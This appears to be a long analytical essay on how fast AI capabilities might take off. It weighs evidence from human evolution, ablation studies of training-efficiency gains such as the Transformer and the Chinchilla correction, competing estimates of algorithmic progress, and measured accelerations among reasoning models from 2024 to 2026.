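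If brain size made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, human evolution is evidence about scaling rather than about a missing ingredient. A brain with three times as many neurons does roughly three times as much computation over the same lifetime. If effective compute in AI grows 40× a year, it triples in about three and a half months, so a similar gap could open within a few months. But AI models have already tripled in size more than six times in four years, according to figures from Yudkowsky and Soares. They give 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for GPT-2 and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The models improved greatly over that time, but no single tripling produced a change like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

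AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI approached human level. Human ancestors may not have been able to add neurons so freely. Herculano-Houzel estimates that each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 350 kilocalories a day more than a chimpanzee's. She argues that apes can't easily find that much extra food and that cooking may have given human ancestors enough energy for a larger brain. Suddenly lifting a constraint like this can cause rapid growth even if the brain's design stays the same.

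In *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans to better "software" rather than brain size. That explanation would fit a missing ingredient much better than an increase in size would. But neuron counts can't confirm it, because brains with the same number of neurons can be wired very differently.

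### What natural selection favoured

Human evolution is a difficult case for Christiano, who expects weaker versions of an important technology to come first. He replies that natural selection at first wasn't favouring the abilities that now set humans apart. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing tools or building up knowledge, so a simple change that would greatly improve either ability could go unused for a very long time. Once circumstances made these abilities advantageous, selection favoured them and they improved quickly. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when their group gains a lot. AI developers want usefulness from the start, so he expects it to improve more steadily. This fits the record of past technologies, in which single features of a product jumped much more often than value for money did.

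Christiano also argues that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence isn't inherently jumpy, but there was a one in three chance of a change in selection that would produce a jump anyway. Even if a jump was certain under the theory that intelligence is inherently jumpy, the human jump favours that theory by at most 3 to 1. Someone who gave the theory a 10% chance beforehand should raise it to no more than 25%. If the chance of such a change was only one in twenty, the limit is 20 to 1, and the same person could go as high as 69%.

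Yudkowsky answers that theories designed to explain away an awkward fact often aren't very probable. He agrees that natural selection wasn't aiming at general ability in either species, and that progress should look different when people aim at it. But he objects that this progress needn't be smooth, and that Christiano never describes an AI that would transform the economy for years without being general enough to go further.

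This is a reasonable objection to treating smooth progress as the default, but Yudkowsky's explanation has a similar gap. He says that no earlier species had most of humans' generality and a tenth of their impact, and he attributes this to how minds work rather than to what selection favoured. *Homo erectus* made stone tools and lived for well over a million years without changing the world much, as one would expect under either explanation.

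### Whether chimpanzees could have had more culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI.

A commenter pointed out that Christiano's view seems to require both answers to be yes. By Ngo's own numbers, the chance of that is only 15% if the answers are independent, which appeared to be strong evidence against Christiano. But Ngo had changed his view of takeoff only slightly. He explained that the argument was a reply to a reply to another argument, which itself only supported the main claim, and that each step left out more of what matters.

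Ngo considered three explanations for why no other species has cultural skills as advanced as human language and teaching. He gave a 40% chance that such skills aren't much use until an animal's memory, reasoning and social skills are nearly human, 45% that they would be useful but selection doesn't favour them directly, and 15% that they are too complex for animals without those other skills. Only the second explanation supports Christiano. If either of the others is right, an AI might gain an important ability suddenly once its other abilities are in place, even if its developers had wanted that ability all along.

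Culture could become useful abruptly once individuals copy skills accurately enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) individuals on average before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make a skill last much longer. One commenter objected that some skills are far easier to copy than others. Individuals might copy fishing reliably long before they can copy house-building, so the number of skills could rise gradually even if each has its own threshold. Ngo accepted the point, but thought that accuracy matters more when skills build on one another.

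Shah thought Ngo's question about chimpanzees missed Christiano's argument. He argued that there must have been simple changes that led to culture, or humans wouldn't have evolved. He imagined studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for work on relativity. He would learn it much faster than a beginner, so his algebra would improve suddenly while his physics improved steadily. It would be odd to blame the sudden improvement on a mistake in how he had studied algebra, because he hadn't been studying it. On this view, developers could use methods as crude as natural selection and still make steady progress, as long as they judged their systems by usefulness.

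Ngo then proposed a clearer thought experiment, in which someone breeds monkeys by choosing the ones that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much smoother than human evolution, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Biologists could study part of this disagreement by checking whether monkeys with slightly more culture than their neighbours have more offspring. If they do, selection favoured culture all along, and Christiano needs another explanation for the jump.

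Ngo's doubts about developers don't depend on the example of monkeys. Researchers choose a training method and a goal, but the training process works out the details, and the goal is often something easy to measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, for instance, and its other skills were by-products. A by-product can improve suddenly, as culture did. Christiano accepts that this happens within a training run, but not that it happens across the whole field, because developers compare the finished systems and keep the more useful ones. An AI can also be useful when it does only part of a job, whereas a wild animal has to manage everything itself.

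Christiano's reply is therefore most convincing for the kinds of AI that companies already sell. It is much weaker for the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, because developers can't steadily make that kind of AI more useful until it has some use.

### Individual ability and accumulated knowledge

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists because humans accumulate knowledge across generations and chimpanzees hardly do. No individual could reach the moon, for example, without knowledge that other people had worked out. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope writes that other animals pass on only their genes, so what they learn during their lives is lost when they die, while humans also pass on some of what they learn, so each generation starts ahead of the one before.

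Suppose a chimpanzee learns 1 unit of knowledge in its lifetime and passes nothing on, while a human learns 3 units and passes on 95% of what they know. The first generation of humans knows three times as much as the chimpanzees. Human knowledge then grows until each generation loses as much as it adds, which happens at 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 units. Humans now know 60 times as much as chimpanzees, although they still learn only three times as fast. The numbers are made up, but the example shows why step 3 of the argument exaggerates the difference between individual minds.

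Unlike early humans, language models start by learning from text that already contains much of what humanity knows, so AI can't gain the benefit of accumulated knowledge for the first time at some later threshold. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) makes a related point about science. Going from no concept of evolution to modern biology was an enormous step, and improving on modern biology can't be a step of the same kind.

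The researcher Lukas Gloor argues that humanity's accumulated knowledge is a reason to expect a fast takeoff. People often describe a *hardware overhang*, in which a new algorithm can immediately use far more computing power than it needs. Gloor suggests a *culture overhang*, in which a new kind of learner can immediately draw on knowledge and tools that took humanity thousands of years to build. The same AI would be much less powerful in the Stone Age than in 1995, and less powerful in 1995 than today.

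Gloor distinguishes what someone can do at their peak from how much they can learn. A Stone Age baby who grew up in a modern home might become a fairly ordinary adult, even though its parents could do almost nothing that modern work requires. Likewise, two AIs that differ slightly in their ability to learn could end up with very different capabilities. Gloor thinks the important skill may be telling good ideas from bad ones. An AI without it would learn from the internet indiscriminately, while one just above the threshold could choose what to study next and get steadily better at choosing. He imagines copies of himself with 1,000 years to study the internet. He expects copies of his 12-year-old self to produce little of value, but thinks copies of his 19-year-old self might produce something extremely useful, and he doubts that the change between those ages has to be gradual.

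Gloor offered these as untested intuitions and said he was less confident of a fast takeoff than its main proponents. Language models have probably used up part of the overhang already, because they turned a vast amount of text into useful abilities without being especially good at choosing what to learn. The rest could still bring an AI quickly to the limit of human knowledge, and combining knowledge from every field might take it past any single expert. To go further, it would need discoveries that nobody has written down.

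### How much one case can support

People can't rerun human evolution to find out which change mattered. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* objects to Pope's account because other explanations fit the same facts. Perhaps early humans already passed on as much knowledge as was worthwhile, and then something else made learning more valuable. Or culture may have become a second evolutionary process once ideas spread to new minds faster than they died out. Each explanation suggests a different threshold to look for in AI.

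Human evolution is also hard to convert into a takeoff speed, because it doesn't show which conversion is right. It took about six million years, which is about 1% of the roughly 600 million years that animals have existed, and 1% of the 70 years of AI research is about eight months. Counting by brain size gave three and a half months. But six million years is also about 240,000 human generations, and nobody expects a takeoff to last for 240,000 generations of AI models.

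The evidence from human evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how it happened, so the existence of human intelligence doesn't show that such a change is common. Some evidence remains, because a species whose intelligence had grown very slowly could ask the same question. Ngo suggests looking for other abrupt changes in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared in a geologically short time. More cases would help show how often small biological changes have very large effects.

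Human evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence by modifying an ape's brain. That makes a large jump to human level more plausible than the record of bridges and ships suggests. It is much less informative about a jump from human level to far beyond it, which a fast takeoff requires. As AI Impacts points out, humans reached human-level intelligence and did not go straight on to something far superior. People usually attribute this to the limits of biological hardware. Yudkowsky expects AI to escape those limits, since developers could add chips or run its thoughts 10,000 times faster, but this argument is about computers, and human evolution provides no evidence for it.

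## Experiments on where gains in training efficiency came from

To measure how much a newer method improved training efficiency, researchers train one language model with an old method and another with the newer one, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. These experiments provide the most direct evidence available on how large advances in AI have been.

### The 22,000× estimate

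Much of this work tries to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that between 2014 and 2023 better training methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have.

They worked from published results. For about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, they recorded the number of parameters *N*, the amount of training text *D* and the loss *L* on standard test texts. They then fitted variants of a formula that relates the three:

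*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*p* + *B*/*D*^*q*

Here *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as if *N* and *D* each grew by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two improvements multiply. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, they would double effective compute every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

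Ho and colleagues also found that the required compute halves roughly every eight months, but the uncertainty is very large. The final version of their paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, halving every 22 months gives a total gain of 30×, while halving every 2 months gives about 10¹⁶×. They are sceptical of the fast end of the interval.

The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ by even 10,000×. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models that performed about equally well, the compute needed halved every 12 to 17 months. Their method also can't reliably show how much any single advance contributed, so the gain could have come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few enormous ones.

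### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that take one component out of a system to see how much worse it gets. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 after each swap.

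| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

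Multiplying even these modest gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they expected the newer versions to give a combined gain of 3.55×, but measured only 1.33×. Over the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T ever did, because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would give the modern engine too much credit.

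Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for three improvements that are hard to test in small models: 2× for *mixture of experts* (a design in which only a few parts of a large network process each piece of text), 3× for better training text, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give a total of 76×, but the estimate from published results is 290 times larger.

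### Why the size of a gain depends on scale

The missing factor could come from methods whose gains grow with compute. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor is *aC*^(−*α*) for the old method and *bC*^(−*β*) for the new one, where *C* is training compute. With a compute-equivalent gain of *f*, the new method needs only *C*/*f* to match the old one, so:

*b*(*C*/*f*)^(−*β*) = *aC*^(−*α*)

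Solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if the new method's exponent is larger. With *α*/*β* = 0.8, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, so it increases tenfold when compute increases 100,000-fold.

Researchers can therefore badly misjudge such an advance if they test it only at small scale. If the new method needs half as much compute to match an old model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, it needs a twentieth as much to match one trained with 10²³ FLOP. Below about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it is worse than the old method. Three labs that measured it correctly at different scales could conclude that it was useless, moderately helpful or a breakthrough.

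Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. Their fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so *α*/*β* is 0.72 and the gain grows by about 1.9× with each tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's gains of 7.9× and 29×, mentioned earlier, are for targets of 3.4 and 2.5 above the floor. On their fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to reach the harder target than the easier one. The gain should therefore grow by 1.9× twice, or about 3.6×, which is close to the 3.7× increase from 7.9× to 29×.

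### The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Extending these curves to the compute that developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77×. That is very large compared with the gains in the ablations, but less impressive as a discontinuity. If effective compute was growing about 12× a year (4× from compute and 3× from methods), 77× equals 21 months of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain statistically at 9.6×, which would be 11 months at that rate.

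The other advance whose gain clearly grew with scale was a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that for every tenfold increase in compute, developers should make their models 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the OpenAI team's error partly to the small size of the models the team had tested.

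Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute developers save by switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule, assuming that the Chinchilla rule is right and that developers had been following Kaplan's. The formula gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 7× at 10²³ and 46× at 10²⁵. The mistake wasted little compute until training runs became huge, which may be why nobody corrected it for two years, as Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Finding it also required many expensive runs.

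By 2023, with typical compute for a notable model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6× from everything else they included

The total is about 3,360×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained in the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two gains make up 88% of the total and 72% of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

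Progress in training efficiency looks very lumpy, with one design change, from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounting for most of it. But the benefit of that change grew over time. Between 2017 and 2023, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown several times larger even if nobody had improved the Transformer, because developers used more compute. Progress measured against the LSTM would therefore have looked steady. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme case in which developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with increasing compute. Its efficiency gain rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

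### How much the extrapolation can bear

These estimates extrapolate from very small models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs that were already old. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the study, called it a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. That version extended the estimate to 2025 and put the gain at more than 20,000×.

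The 3,360× estimate is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the total in every version they tried, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more secure than the estimate of its size.

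The LSTM may also have done badly because nobody knows how to train a large one. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of training steps for both, but accept that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, many researchers thought stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a study found that good settings removed most of the difference.

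A smaller doubt concerns the improvements that the paper treats as independent of scale. The fitted exponent is 0.089 for the Transformer with four older components and 0.093 for the modern one, which the paper regards as nearly identical. But under the formula above, the two fitted curves imply that the newer components' combined gain rises from about 1.1× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.9× at 10²². That is still modest, but small runs can't easily distinguish a fixed gain from one that slowly doubles.

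### What small tests miss

The idea that the largest advances need scale came from an earlier study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which used published results to estimate the gains from seven advances. It estimated the Transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, based on how much compute the Transformer and the best earlier systems had needed for translation. This comparison is useful because it measures the Transformer against its actual rivals, some of which were better than an LSTM.

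They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with five of these advances.

| Advance | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation) | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
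| Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of words | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first three rows as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it. The last two improved with size, as the researchers expected, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The combined gain from the first three fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, although a gain independent of compute should have stayed the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. The sparse-attention figure is also odd, because the larger model ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's own definition. The experiment shows that gains can change a lot over a small range of sizes, but not how large any of them become at the scale of a leading model.

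The size of an advance can remain uncertain long after its discovery, as it has for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at about 2×. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7× to 11×, although the higher figure comes from comparing two companies' models that differ in many other ways. Forethought cites two studies designed to measure how the gain grows with compute. Both found that it keeps rising, but one found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred times less compute.

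If the right figure for 2023 is 7× instead of 2×, the total in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction rises from 3,360× to about 12,000×, and the share from scale-dependent advances rises from 88% to 97%. Many leading models already use mixture of experts, and anyone with enough compute can test it. If estimates for it still differ by a factor of ten, estimates for an undiscovered method are likely to be much worse.

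Small tests can also overstate how much a method will help at large scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the practice of removing poor text before training. Filtering helps when compute is scarce, but its benefit shrinks as compute grows, and with enough compute, filtering nothing works best. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

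Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the most valuable advances are hard to find without a lot of compute, because they look unpromising in small experiments. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can run several small experiments and extrapolate the trend. He adds that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains.

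Both may be right, since how surprising a gain is depends on how much more compute the real run uses than the test. If a gain grows as fast as the Transformer's did, a 2× gain in a test becomes about 26× with 10,000 times the compute, but a lab that also tested at intermediate sizes would expect the increase.

A method whose advantage grows with scale also becomes easier to find as it becomes more valuable, which limits how long it can stay hidden. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. But more compute doesn't help people find a method if nobody tries it at large scale, as with the neglected research that Byrnes has in mind.

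### A race to train a small model

The best public data on ordinary improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Contestants use a fixed collection of text and eight H100 chips, and everyone can see and reuse the record-holder's code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the contest and counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× improvement, or an average of 4.6% per record.

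METR's researcher used an AI coding tool to classify each record by how original its idea was and where it came from. The only one classed as a breakthrough was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that developers of much larger models later adopted. More routine contributions, such as switching to a newly released software library, account for about 21× of the 31×, while the breakthrough and all other deep ideas together account for only about 1.5×. On this evidence, an idea's originality is a poor predictor of how much it improves efficiency.

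The pace was also uneven. The record time had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. By May 2026 the gains were tiny. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students, after dozens of failed experiments, cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

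An AI agent named Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a simple bug that the contest's many human contributors had missed for months.

The speedrun contest could hardly have produced a big scale-dependent advance. Every entry trains a model of roughly the same size, so a method that helps only in larger models would never set a record. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) compares gains in the main contest with gains in one for models about three times larger. The gains were very similar, though slightly larger in the smaller models. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some of the tricks won't work at larger scale. The contest is therefore good evidence that most improvements to a mature method are small, but it provides very weak evidence about how large the gains from a new method could be.

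The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the starting date. A 31× gain in 22 months is about 6.6× a year. But many early entries used techniques that other researchers had already published, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6× a year.

### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of the overall rate range from about 1.3× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things.

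*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the case for the slow end. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- ways to handle much longer texts, which he thinks are important but can't quantify
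- engineering that makes better use of a particular set of chips, which can't go beyond 100% of what the chips can do
- better training data, including text written by experts or by larger models
- changes that add new abilities instead of saving compute, such as training models to reason

Byrnes checked his account against the nanochat project. In January 2026 its creator, Andrej Karpathy, reported training a model to GPT-2's level for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019 (Willison, 2026). That is a 600× fall, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6× of it, better algorithms 5×, engineering 2.5× and better data 8×. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

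Gundlach's speedrun analysis questions how much of this came from better data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which is inefficient. Training once on a larger amount of text of the same quality would have saved a lot of compute. Gundlach guesses that better text alone gave only a 2× to 4× gain.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much faster estimate of about 4× a year. He said leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. At 4× a year, one 10× improvement is worth 20 months of progress in methods, while a year's progress takes nearly eight improvements of 1.2×. If Amodei is right, progress inside the labs is much more uneven than in the speedrun, but its largest jumps are still far smaller than those Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect.

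Byrnes doubts the 4× figure. He thinks it implies a total gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, and he can't see where that much would have come from. He suspects double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster runs at 40% of its capacity instead of 60%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5× improvement in methods, but anyone who also counts the new chips at full value counts the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

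One of his readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, and that progress may have been slower before then. Another objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six changes, while the field has produced more than 40, and that Muon alone gives a gain of about 2×. One of the study's authors replied that it covers innovations only up to 2023. The slow estimates may well have missed a more recent acceleration.

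A separate problem with the estimate from published results is that Ho and colleagues assumed all labs use equally good methods at any given time. The labs with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate their contributions statistically. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction. In an assessment for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the study reported.

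The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match a level of performance since a model first reached it. From 2023 to 2025, that compute fell by 16× a year at the median level of performance, and by 60× a year in a weighted average. The author chose the weights by judgment, and expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

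Estimating the yearly gain in training efficiency by comparing two models can go badly wrong when the models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

Matching an existing model's ability is also easier than being the first to reach it. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% of the compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so the saving doesn't show that a developer could have reached a new level of ability with 3% of the usual compute. For takeoff, catch-up rates are more relevant to how long a leader can stay ahead than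 to how much it could gain from one discovery.

How large a given jump would look depends on which of these rates is used. The table shows how long a 1,000× gain would take at each rate if training compute also grows 4× a year.

| Estimate | What improved | Gain per year | Time to gain 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3× | 4.2 years |
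| Gundlach's speedrun analysis | Training of GPT-2-sized models, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 3.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods and data for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.8 years |
| Amodei | Methods at leading labs in 2025 | 4× | 2.5 years |
| MIRI | Compute needed to match earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 1.3 years |

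A sudden 1,000× gain would therefore be a discontinuity of about one to four years. If methods have improved very little since the Transformer, we should expect fewer large advances from the usual kind of research, but any that did arrive would be a bigger break with the past.

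## Breaks in trend among leading models, 2024 to 2026

Progress among the leading AI models seems to have sped up in 2024 and again around the start of 2026. Researchers can already test the models behind both changes, but still disagree about how large each change was.

The 2024 change came with reasoning models. After pretraining, these models go through a long stage of *reinforcement learning*, in which they practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. If a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets the right answer 4 times, training makes the steps in those 4 attempts more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely. After many problems, the model writes much longer working, tries several approaches and corrects some of its own mistakes. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies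 the knowledge and later training lets the model get at it.

Epoch AI estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10×, or seven to eight months of progress if effective compute grows 40× a year. The estimate covers only the immediate improvement. If reasoning models also improve faster than earlier models, the gain keeps growing after release.

### Testing for a change of pace

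A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because models soon go from failing most of it to passing most of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI spells out the method for a related index of maths tests. Each model has an ability *θ* and each question has a difficulty *b*. The chance that the model answers correctly is

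1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

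Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress changed on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the maths index, an index based on WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), and METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because time horizons grow by multiples, Epoch AI used their logarithm.

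It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is one straight line, which means constant progress. Another uses two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allows a single bend wherever that best fits the data. The other five curve upward, and the steepest of them reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a short run of them, would change which curve predicted best.

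Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines did best across those three. Reasoning models began above the earlier line and then improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, some of the upward curves did about as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it settled at a new steady pace or is still speeding up. Those two possibilities imply very different takeoffs.

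WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have been missed. Progress sped up on the other three measures, which mostly cover maths and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

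There is some evidence that benchmarks overstate how well models do on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent rate of growth the estimates are about a year and a half ahead of OpenAI's internal horizon. Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than it would have on the benchmark trend.

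### An advance that kept growing

METR first estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, which means they grow 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that adding more models from 2024 and 2025 shortened the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months, or growth of roughly 10× a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

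The forum comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to expect the faster pace to end. Companies at first used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase the reinforcement learning amount very quickly. Once the two amounts are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. The comment suggested that if this happened soon, the whole period of faster growth would push the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

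Doubling every 3.6 months for two years gives 6.7 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace of one every 7 months. The extra doublings would have taken almost 23 months at the old pace. So if reasoning models account for all of the extra speed, their effect grew from what looked like seven or eight months of progress when OpenAI released o1 to nearly two years of progress by late 2026. They may not account for all of it, because companies also had more computing power and better AI help by then.

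### GPT-4o and o3

The apparent size of an advance can depend heavily on the measure used. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, about a year after GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149.

The 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart. At that rate of improvement, o3 was about 15 months ahead of GPT-4o. If earlier models had been improving half as fast, the same gap would represent two and a half years of progress. On pretraining loss, o3 was hardly ahead of GPT-4o.

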